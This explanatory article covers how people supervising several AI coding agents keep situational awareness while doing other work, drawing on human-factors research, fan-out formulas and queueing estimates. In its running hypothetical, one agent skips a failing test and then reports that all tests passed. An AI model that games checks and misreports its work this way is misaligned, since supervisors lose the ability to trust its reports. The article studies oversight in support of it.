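# How human supervisors of AI agents keep situational awareness while also doing other work

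## What supervising an AI agent involves and what situational awareness means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A supervisor is the person who delegates work to an agent and has to catch its failures. Supervisors seldom sit and watch their agents. They write, go to meetings or start more agents while the first ones work. Engineers knew a version of this job from cockpits and factories long before language models, and called it supervisory control. It means directing an automated process by planning, instructing, monitoring and intervening, while the machine does the task itself. A supervisor's situational awareness is, roughly, how well she knows what is going on, and it is hard to keep while she is concentrating on other work.

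In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online shop has until noon to finish a design document. Before she starts writing, she opens three terminal windows and gives a coding agent a task in each. Agent A fixes a bug that charges some customers twice, agent B adds gift cards to the checkout page, and agent C writes tests for the order history. Each agent's continuous run on its task is a session. As a session runs, its window fills with a trace, which is the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the results its tools return. The developer glances at the windows between paragraphs. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same setup, and three sessions at a time was the most common arrangement among the 14 developers interviewed for the study.

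### From Sheridan's five stages to seven

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people direct aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, divided the supervisor's job into five stages. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In planning, the supervisor works out what the process and the machine can do, and settles the goal, the limits and the general approach. She then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions it can execute. She monitors the run to judge whether it is going as intended, and if it is not, she intervenes by revising the instructions or taking more direct control. When the job has ended satisfactorily, she learns from it by reviewing events and decisions to improve the next plan. Intervening can lead back to teaching many times within one job, while learning leads to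 the plan for the next job.

Park and colleagues studied whether this scheme still fits when the machine is a coding agent. They recruited 20 developers with at least three years of professional or research experience, then excluded one who could not use a regular agent setup on the day. Each developer brought a real task that would fit into about 40 minutes. The researchers watched over Zoom while the developers worked with their own agents and thought aloud. Then they explained Sheridan's stages and asked the developers to diagram their own way of supervising, which did not have to follow those stages. Three of the researchers built a first framework from eight of the sessions and compared it with each of the other eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop to reach a final framework of seven stages.

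| Sheridan | Park and colleagues | The developer with three agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan, and the first round of Teach | Plan | She writes down what each agent has to do and which files it must leave alone |
| Monitor, during the run | Monitor | She reads agent A's trace as it appears |
| No separate stage | Wait | She goes back to her document |
| Monitor, judging the result | Review | She runs the tests and tries out the gift cards |
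| Intervene, then Teach | Teach | She tells agent B that refunds must also work |
| Intervene, by taking over | Manual Fix | She corrects a label herself because that is quicker |
| Learn | Update Assets | She adds a rule to a file that agents read before their next task |

An agent can act on plain language, so for most of these developers the plan served as the instruction, and Teach came to mean only correcting things afterwards. Review became separate from Monitor because the developers treated watching a run and judging its result as separate work. Sheridan's supervisor kept what she learned in her head, but these developers wrote some of what they learned into files for the agent.

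The Wait stage matters most for people with other work to do. Developers stressed the difference between following a run and leaving it alone. While an agent worked, one developer planned the next task and gave instructions for it; another turned to other work, "or I just watch YouTube". A third read the trace for a while, did something else, and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong on returning. A supervisor can thus switch between Monitor and Wait many times within one run, deciding each time whether to pay attention to the agent.

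Many of these waits are too short to be much use. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). They timed each request from the developer's instruction until the agent handed back control. Half of the requests took 38 seconds or less, but the average was 4.3 minutes, and one in a hundred took about 44 minutes or longer. When a supervisor turns to her document, she often cannot know whether the agent will be done before she finishes a sentence or whether she has time to write a whole page.

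The KAIST sessions probably understate the waiting. People who share their screen and talk to a researcher are less free to turn to something else than people working alone, and 40 minutes leaves little time for long runs. Showing everyone Sheridan's stages before they drew may also have steered the diagrams, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Their second source, public Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, had neither problem. In a sample of 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about Review, 74 about Wait and 73 about Monitor. These counts reflect what people chose to write about in threads that a language model had preselected, not how many hours they spent on each activity, but waiting came up about as often as monitoring. The researchers did not measure which way of dividing one's effort catches more errors.

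### The three levels of situational awareness

Human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the usual definition of situational awareness in 1988, dividing it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert report largely concerned with military teams, quotes this definition and cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. That evidence comes from fields such as military aviation and predates today's coding agents. But the three levels also apply to supervising coding agents, because the developer's morning can go wrong at each of them.

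Twenty minutes in, agent A stops and posts a question about whether customers who have already paid twice should get an automatic refund. Its window is hidden behind the document, so the developer doesn't see the question until 11:40. This is a failure of perception. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed described missing agents that had stalled or needed input, and losing track of which session was working on which feature. Until the developer notices, the agent sits idle. In the TraceLab logs, gaps before the person's next message made up 92% of all session time. Sessions left open for days inflate that figure, but the share was still 64% when every gap was capped at an hour. The gaps also include time people spent reading, thinking and taking breaks, so they don't show how much time was lost to unseen questions.

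One of Agent B's tests keeps failing, and the agent marks it to be skipped. The last line in the agent's window is a report that all tests passed, which the developer takes to mean that gift cards work. She perceives the line but misunderstands it, which is a failure of comprehension.

The third failure is harder to spot because nothing is wrong for most of the morning. As part of its bug fix, agent A renames a field in the order records, while agent C is writing tests that use the old name. Both sessions are going well, and the developer has an accurate picture of each. But when she combines the two sets of changes, the new tests break. To project that, she would have had to compare the two agents' plans.

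A louder alert would have drawn the developer's attention to agent A's question, but not to the skipped test or the renamed field. Long and colleagues similarly note of their own supervision tool that knowing an agent has finished, is stuck or is waiting for an answer does not establish that its code is correct. The National Academies add that information held by one team member does not help if the member who needs it does not have it. Agent B's trace showed the skipped test, but the developer needed to know about it to decide whether to release the feature.

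### Complacency, bias, the out-of-the-loop problem and approval fatigue

Researchers have names for the ways in which supervisors lose awareness, and people often mix them up.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its risks require, typically while other tasks compete for attention. For example, a developer whose agents did well all last week might check on them only twice an hour today, even though one of them is editing payment code.

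Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, an agent reports that its change is ready to merge, and the supervisor merges it without opening the changed files. This differs from complacency because the supervisor has read the recommendation, whereas a complacent supervisor has not looked.

People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task are slower and worse at detecting failures and taking over control. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. When the double charge returns that afternoon, she spends an hour finding her way around code she would have known well if she had written it.

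Approval fatigue is the decline in a supervisor's attention to an agent's permission requests as they accumulate. For example, a supervisor might read the first request word by word, but by the thirtieth approve a command that deletes a table of orders by pressing Enter without reading it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recounts the experiments behind complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem, which were done on older kinds of automation. Few tests have been done on AI agents. *Task-State Governance* (2026) connects automation bias to passive monitoring of agents that are highly but imperfectly competent, a description that fits the three agents in the example. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper that reviews the older research, argues that the work of overseeing agents itself degrades the overseer. That claim is inferred from research on other machines and still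 needs to be tested on AI agents. It is easier to accept the point in *Looks Fine to Me* that a person can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention. The developer answered thirty requests that morning, so a log of her clicks would make her look busy even if she had barely read them.

### How an agent differs from an autopilot

When a pilot sets an altitude for the autopilot to hold, the instruction has one meaning and the machine has few ways of carrying it out. Telling an AI agent to "fix the double charge" leaves far more undecided, such as whether to refund past customers and whether renaming a field is acceptable. One of the KAIST participants said that a plan never captures all of one's intent and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses that become visible only at review. The supervisor therefore has to watch for competent work on a slightly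 wrong goal as well as for breakdowns.

She also leaves most decisions about method to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model sorted the decisions in these sessions and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own classifier, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But Liu, Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, which uses GitHub Copilot traces covering 13 million sessions from June 2026. Users gave sparse instructions, and each one started a long autonomous loop.

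AI agents also write faster than their supervisors can read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Zhu and colleagues measured median output speeds of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. By this conversion, a single agent writes some 1,500 to 2,100 words a minute, six to nine times as fast as its supervisor reads. Brysbaert cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, so a supervisor who keeps up with the agent's output is scanning it.

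Two corrections lower the ratio. First, agents spend more than half of their working time waiting for tools to finish. Dividing all the output in the TraceLab logs by all the time the agents spent on requests gives about 19 tokens a second, or three and a half times reading speed. Second, some of that output is internal reasoning, which the logs store only in encrypted form. Reasoning makes up about two fifths of Codex's output. If Claude's share is similar, one agent still produces the rest of its output roughly twice as fast as one person can read, and this developer has three agents. But the count leaves out the files and test logs that the tools return, and much of the output is code, which probably takes longer to read than Brysbaert's prose. The logs end in June 2026, and newer models may run at other speeds.

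In Anthropic's data, each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which takes about ten minutes to read. A supervisor who gives one instruction to each of three agents therefore has about half an hour of reading to do on top of their other work.

The supervisor cannot read everything, so she relies on summaries that the agent also writes. A pilot can check an autopilot against a separate instrument, the altimeter, but the line about the passing tests came from the same system that had skipped one. Long and colleagues designed their tool with this problem in mind. An agent's completion message prompts the developer to verify the result, and the task moves to "done" only after she has.

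An agent is easier to supervise than an aircraft in one respect. An aircraft that drifts off course may need correcting within seconds, whereas a bad code change usually sits in a file until somebody merges it. This is presumably why the KAIST developers could make Review a separate stage and spend part of the run on other work. The National Academies describe a comparable arrangement for AI that works too fast, or on too much data, for people to follow. The human isn't expected to step in before an error happens, but can switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards. That is tolerable for code in a separate copy of the project, but it doesn't help with an action that takes effect at once, like the deletion of the table of orders.

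## How other work erodes awareness of an automated system

The developer in the example missed agent A's question because a document covered the agent's window, but she might well have missed it on a bigger screen too, because she was writing. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades how people lose track of the machines they oversee and have found several causes that tend to occur together. Work that needs constant attention leaves less of it for the machine. People have little reason to look at a machine that keeps behaving the same way. They also understand a situation less well when they watch it than when they act in it, and watching for a long time tires them. The experiments behind these findings used simulated cockpits, control rooms and vehicles, and few researchers have repeated them with AI agents.

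### Attention goes to the task that demands it

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults three tasks on one computer screen, loosely modelled on flying. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window. They watched four gauges and responded when a pointer went out of range. They kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and occasionally a pump failed for a minute.

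In the first of two experiments, software took over one of the jobs for ten minutes and then handed it back. During those ten minutes, people did better at some of their remaining jobs, tracking the circle more accurately and responding faster to the gauges. Fuel management also improved, but scores varied so much between people that the gain could have been chance.

The software also made small mistakes, and the researchers asked people to report any they had noticed. People reported 50% of the mistakes in tracking, 40% of those in watching the gauges and 25% of those in managing the fuel. These figures reflect memory as well as attention, because the researchers did not ask after every block, so that people would not start looking for mistakes. But they fit the improvement in the jobs people still did themselves, where people used at least part of the attention that automation had freed.

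That is sensible, and it's why people delegate work. People also performed about as well when they took a job back after ten minutes away as they had before. But with only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small decline.

Switching between other work and agents can also reduce a supervisor's awareness of the agents. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, interrupted 44 new graduates preparing to become controllers and found that the interruptions lowered their situation awareness. In a second experiment, with 80 graduates, the effect depended on whether the tasks were visual or auditory. A developer who pauses writing to read an agent's trace is switching between two visual, text-based tasks, but the study did not test that kind of work.

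### The gauge experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments involving 40 people, which they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. The second experiment in the 1992 report appears to be the earlier of the two, and the report describes its procedure in detail.

People did the tracking and fuel jobs by hand throughout, while software watched the gauges. In every ten-minute block the gauges developed 16 faults at unpredictable moments. When the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on. The person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to see that a pointer had shifted and press the right key, after which the gauge reset itself.

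The researchers varied how reliable the software was. In every block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and 9 of 16 for others. In a third arrangement, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone beforehand to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

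In the first ten minutes, people using automation with constant reliability and people using automation with alternating reliability did not differ significantly. In each of the eleven blocks that followed, the alternating-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did everything by hand, and they responded equally fast, so differences in skill or haste don't explain the gap.

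For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had worked with software of constant reliability caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others, because a hundred minutes of unchanging routine had made them worse at catching them.

The 1992 results do not quite fit the idea that people stop checking a machine because it is reliable. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two, although they had far more reason to look. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first use it and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. They expected changes in reliability to keep that attitude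 from becoming fixed.

The subgroups were small, however, so the lack of a difference between good and mediocre software is weak evidence. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job manually. A machine's track record therefore probably does affect how closely people monitor it, but a poor record doesn't guarantee that they will monitor it well.

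The second experiment in the 1993 paper bears most directly on supervisors with other work. People who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. People could therefore see the faults, but they missed them when they also had to steer a circle and fill tanks.

The combined score of person and machine can hide this problem. In the blocks where the software caught 14 of 16 faults, the two together would have handled at least 87.5% of them even if the person had never looked at the gauges. Someone judging by the results would have seen little wrong until the software was off. The 1992 report suggests that the same could happen with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but the researchers did not test that.

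### A missed failure does not prove complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the implication in the word "complacency" that the person did something wrong. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so the best she can do is check each as often as its behaviour and the seriousness of a miss require. Even on the best schedule, she will miss failures that start and end between checks. Infrequent checking is therefore a fault only if it falls below the optimal rate, and counting missed failures does not show what that rate is.

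In the gauge experiment, a fault was visible for at most ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges exactly once every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the faults that the software missed. To catch them all, she would have had to look every ten seconds. Whether one glance every 30 seconds was too few depends on how much tracking accuracy a caught fault was worth, which the participants were not told. They were told only to concentrate on the other two jobs and also catch every miss, and it may not have been possible to do both.

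The objection has a reasonable answer, at least for this experiment. People using automation with alternating reliability had the same screen and instructions as those using automation with constant reliability, but caught many more faults. They did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. If checking more closely did not hurt their other tasks, the constant-reliability group could have done it too, and was checking less than it should have. I would call this only suggestive, because fuel scores in particular varied a lot between people, which could have hidden a real drop in performance. A record of where people looked, compared with a calculated ideal, would be better evidence than a count of misses.

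The same reasoning applies to a developer who checks her agents twice an hour. Whether she is complacent depends on how quickly an agent can do damage and how serious the damage would be. A supervisor can calculate a suitable checking interval from these two factors. Neither an overlooked error nor a week without problems is enough to show whether she is complacent.

Carelessness is a poor explanation even when people do check too little. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They attribute the overlap between complacency and automation bias to the central role of attention in both. There is therefore little support for managers responding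 to a missed failure by reminding everyone to be careful.

### Why giving up the other work is not enough

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that supervisors cannot stay aware of a system just by dropping their other tasks and watching it. She cited Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, and concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

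In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and reported when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. Later researchers found similar declines in people watching for computer intrusions, operating partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes. Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for a gradual decline, but it is a bad idea to rely on someone watching a screen all afternoon when little happens on it.

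This seems to contradict the good results of the people who watched only the gauges. The difference is probably due to how long they watched and how much there was to see. Their sessions lasted 30 minutes, and on the schedule in the 1992 report, the better software missed a fault every five minutes on average and the worse software missed one about every minute and a half. A supervisor whose agent makes one serious mistake a week has much less to see, so she can lose awareness whether or not she is also doing other work.

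### Watching and acting build different knowledge

Even a person who watches a machine constantly may know less than one who operates it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge to a problem. They varied how much of the decision-making they left to the person, and then the expert system failed.

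People with lower situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had held beforehand. They understood less of what the information meant, but still perceived the basic facts about as well as those who worked without automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. That is an inference, since automation also changes the feedback people get and how vigilant they are, but it fits the finding that people still perceived the facts.

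Bainbridge had described the missing knowledge twelve years earlier. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind the results of her own predictions and decisions, such as which temperature is about to rise and what she will do when it does, rather than a list of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare and must act on the little she can see.

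Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into two parts, detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. Their example is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot was working properly, but the pilots didn't understand what they had told it to do.

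So reading agent A's entire trace would not teach the developer everything she would have learned by fixing the double charge herself. She would know which files had changed, but she would be less likely to know which other solutions would have failed and why, which she would need to know if the fix broke.

### Bainbridge's argument, premise by premise

*Ironies of Automation* is still the most cited statement of the problem, and it is an argument more than a study. Bainbridge was writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and similar processes. Her reasoning about the operator runs roughly as follows:

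1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is mostly to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone, when it goes wrong.
2. Takeovers happen when something unusual is going on. The operator then needs more skill than average, and less other work.
3. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them, so an operator who has only been monitoring has less of both.
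4. Good decisions also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which someone who has not been controlling it does not have.
5. People cannot watch for rare abnormalities for long, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm itself stops working, and the operator is no better at watching an alarm.
6. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and more precisely than a person. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

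Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The problem gets worse as automation improves, because operators who rarely need to intervene get little practice at it. She suggested that the most successful systems might need the largest investment in training.

According to Bainbridge, several obvious remedies fail. Operators can be required to log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial computer failures could keep operators alert, but they stop trusting a computer that fails more often. Having operators check every decision can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators did worse with computer help because they made all the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

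She also saw that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault. If a valve slowly leaks, the controller compensates, and the readings stay normal until it can no longer compensate. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully.

Some of the premises are stronger than others. The third and fourth rest on observations of real operators, and Endsley and Kiris's results later supported the fourth. The sixth is the boldest, and it holds only where checking a decision is about as hard as making it. Bainbridge allowed for other exceptions. She recommended automatic shutdown where a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, which means nobody has to take over in a hurry.

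### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, people with more automation should perform better when it works and worse when it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, from those that only gather or analyse information to those that also choose an action or carry it out.

Higher degrees of automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but they were also associated with lower situational awareness and worse performance after a failure. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall." The harm was most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as AI agents do.

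Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how far this applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulation. The objection is serious because real operators know their plant, work with colleagues and have procedures to follow, while participants in many laboratory experiments have learned an artificial task shortly before the test.

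Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the plant study was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, didn't measure routine performance and assessed awareness inappropriately. The study may also have included too few people to detect the effect, and the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These criticisms weaken the plant study but don't make it evidence for the lumberjack effect. The effect is well supported in simplified tasks, but its size among experienced professionals is still uncertain.

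In a simulated air traffic control task, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation missed if they had been using a lower degree of automation (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*). *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) examines the use of lower- and higher-degree automation together. The combination could help when the higher-degree automation fails and the lower-degree aid keeps working, but could do harm if both fail. A similar risk arises when a supervisor uses one AI system to summarise the work of another and both misread the task in the same way.

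*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016) describes research on operators who stay with a first failure longer than with later ones. This tendency varied with their working memory and their ability to sustain attention. A developer absorbed in agent A's bug might similarly be slow to turn to agent B.

*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, examines whether being good at multitasking protects a supervisor. The study used simulated air traffic control with imperfect automation and looked at the benefits and drawbacks of supervising it. In the doctoral thesis *Less is More*, Greenwell-Barnden set out to test whether a profile of someone's multitasking ability can predict how well they work with automation that supports multitasking.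 Neither study is a basis for choosing who should supervise AI agents, because air traffic controllers and developers handle very different tasks at once.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

A developer who writes a design document while three agents run has competing work, which was the condition that mattered most in the gauge experiments. The document probably takes more thought than keeping a circle in the middle of a window, as participants did. Agents can also fail without warning, like the software in the experiments. The green light stayed on when the software missed a fault, and agent B reported that all tests had passed after it had skipped one.

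In other respects, the experiments were easier than supervising agents. Participants knew that a fault would show as a pointer moving away from its usual position. An agent's mistake may be a sensible-looking function that charges the wrong customer, which nobody can see at a glance. Detection rates for gauges are therefore a poor guide to how many such mistakes a supervisor would catch, even with her full attention.

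A supervisor has more time to catch an agent's mistakes if they can wait for review. A gauge fault vanished after ten seconds, so frequent glances mattered more than they do for an error that will still be there at the end. She can also usually stop an agent without losing much, which removes much of the pressure that Bainbridge's operators faced.

It is less clear whether agents resemble the constant or the alternating software. Their performance varies from task to task and can change when a company releases a new model, which might keep supervisors alert. But the alternating software failed often enough for people to notice that its reliability changed. A developer whose agents have handled fifty small tasks without trouble has seen much closer to constant reliability, and she may be just as trusting when she gives them a far harder task. No experiment described here tested this.

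Bainbridge's sixth premise is weaker for agents than for plant computers. A supervisor can't follow an agent's decisions as fast as it makes them, but she can often check the result without repeating the work. For instance, she can place a test order to check that the customer is charged only once. Such tests find only the faults she thinks to look for, and they help much less when the agent has written a market analysis.

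Unlike the gauge software, agents can also explain their reasoning. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is closer to this situation than the older studies. People supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. When they had information only about their current route, access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the agent's reasoning came with further information that made the situation ambiguous, they became more complacent and performed worse. In a second experiment, where people could also see information about the suggested route, the agent's reasoning had little effect.

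One of the main measures was how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, which reflects automation bias rather than a failure to look. The agent also predates language models and gave short, fixed messages. Today's agents produce far longer explanations, and a supervisor with a document to finish has to decide whether to read them.

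## Choosing how many agents to run and how often to check them

Every agent the developer starts gives her more to read and more questions to answer, so her attention is easiest to protect before she starts them. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one person to direct several ground robots. They worked out an upper limit called fan-out, the number of agents or machines that one person can keep working acceptably. In the simulations reviewed in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did by themselves.

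### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long an agent can run without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor must attend to the agent before she can leave it alone again. While one agent runs unattended, she can visit others, and the number of visits that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Counting the first agent as well gives

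fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent can run for 12 minutes between visits, and each visit takes 3 minutes. After visiting agent A, the developer has 12 minutes to visit four other agents before A needs her again. Her fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5.

With five agents, visits would fill her whole day and leave no time for other work. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy percent of a 15-minute round is ten and a half minutes, which is enough time to visit three agents.

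A visit may also take longer than three minutes. When the developer returns to agent B, she has to recall what she asked for and check the agent's progress before deciding anything. If this reorientation adds one minute, a visit takes 4 minutes and fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4. The extra minute is an assumption. Cummings and Mitchell tracked people's cursors and clicks, but could not tell from this data when someone understood a problem again.

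Each agent now takes 4 minutes out of every 16, or a quarter of her time. If she has committed half her day to the design document, she can run two agents. But she has to alternate between about eight minutes of visits and eight minutes of writing, because if she wrote for four hours without a break, both agents would soon be idle or off course. She should also visit the agents back to back, because she has to reorient herself each time she returns to the document.

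Many coding tasks take less than twelve minutes. Requests in the TraceLab logs ran for 4.3 minutes on average, which gives a fan-out of about 2.4 with three-minute visits. According to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without human intervention. At that rate, one agent takes up most of a supervisor's time. But the longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A supervisor may therefore have to attend to the same tool constantly or hardly at all, depending on the task she gives it.

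These running times are only a rough guide to neglect time, because an agent can go wrong long before it stops, and a stopped agent may be able to wait harmlessly.

The supervisor has more control over interaction time, since she decides how much to read. Reading everything Claude Code writes in response to an average instruction takes about ten minutes. If she did that on each visit, her fan-out would be only 2.2, even with agents that could run alone for 12 minutes.

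### Waiting for a supervisor who has not noticed

In the basic formula, the supervisor notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help. They counted the wait while the supervisor works out the problem and enters a solution as part of interaction time. A vehicle may also wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another one, or wait because the supervisor has lost situational awareness and does not know that it needs help, as when agent A's question sat behind the document until 11:40.

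They added the queueing time and the unnoticed time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the developer's agents wait unnoticed for an average of 8 minutes before each 4-minute visit, her fan-out drops from 4 to 12/(4 + 8) + 1 = 2.

The revised formula treats waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time, but she spends those eight minutes writing. She could take on more agents if she accepted that all of them would wait longer. Cummings and Mitchell call their result a more conservative upper limit, and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control. How much the waiting matters depends on the work. A drone that nobody redirects may fly into a threat area, whereas a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question only loses time.

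In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were military officers or officer trainees, and none had operated drones in service. The drones followed planned routes on their own. Participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and in most versions of the task they also gave the commands to arm and fire. As a side task, they answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two half-hour sessions, a quieter one with seven replanning events and a busier one with 13.

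The drones waited an average of 82 seconds during an interaction, while someone solved a problem, and 35 seconds in a queue. Waits that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to lost awareness, when no one had yet noticed a problem, averaged 264 seconds. These waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

Including the measured waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning display. Three of the displays were a plain table, a timeline, and a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. The prediction still fell by 36% with the fourth and most automated display, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

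The recommendations backfired because people who received them kept trying to perfect the schedule and failed to notice drones that needed help. In the busier session, their drones waited unnoticed for significantly longer than those of people using the most automatic version. A developer could make the same mistake by using her breaks from writing to arrange her task board while agent A waits for an answer.

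The exact percentages deserve little weight. Only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell caution that such a small sample limits how far the results apply. They also recorded a loss of awareness when a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, so someone who was thinking hard without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware. A developer who misses an agent's question because she is busy writing does not fit this definition, so the experiment is little help in estimating how long her agents would wait.

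### When several agents need attention at once

The timetable for five agents works only if they need the supervisor one after another. In practice, agents finish or get stuck at irregular intervals, and she can deal with only one difficult problem at a time. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose runs still average 12 minutes and visits 4 minutes, but both vary at random, with short times common and long ones rare. If the supervisor does nothing else and responds as soon as she is free, the averages are as follows.

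| Number of agents | Share of her time spent on visits | Average wait before a visit starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | none |
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minute |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes |

The simple formula allows four agents, but with four, each request waits about as long as the supervisor's visit takes. This happens even though she is idle a fifth of the time, because she can't save her free minutes for when three agents need her at once. To stay below the 70% limit, she can run at most three agents.

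Agents wait longer when their supervisor is also doing other work. If she checks on them every 20 minutes while working on a document, a request that arrives at a random moment waits 10 minutes on average before she sees it.

The fan-out formula also assumes that the machines are alike and work independently, which is often untrue of coding agents. Any two agents could conflict, as agents A and C did over the renamed field, and the number of pairs rises from three with three agents to ten with five. When tasks touch the same files, she should run fewer agents than the formula allows.

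### A model for choosing the checking interval

The supervisor won't get an alert about a mistake like agent B's skipped test, so she also has to check on the agents unprompted. If she checks too often, she gets little else done, but the longer she waits between checks, the more damage a mistake can do.

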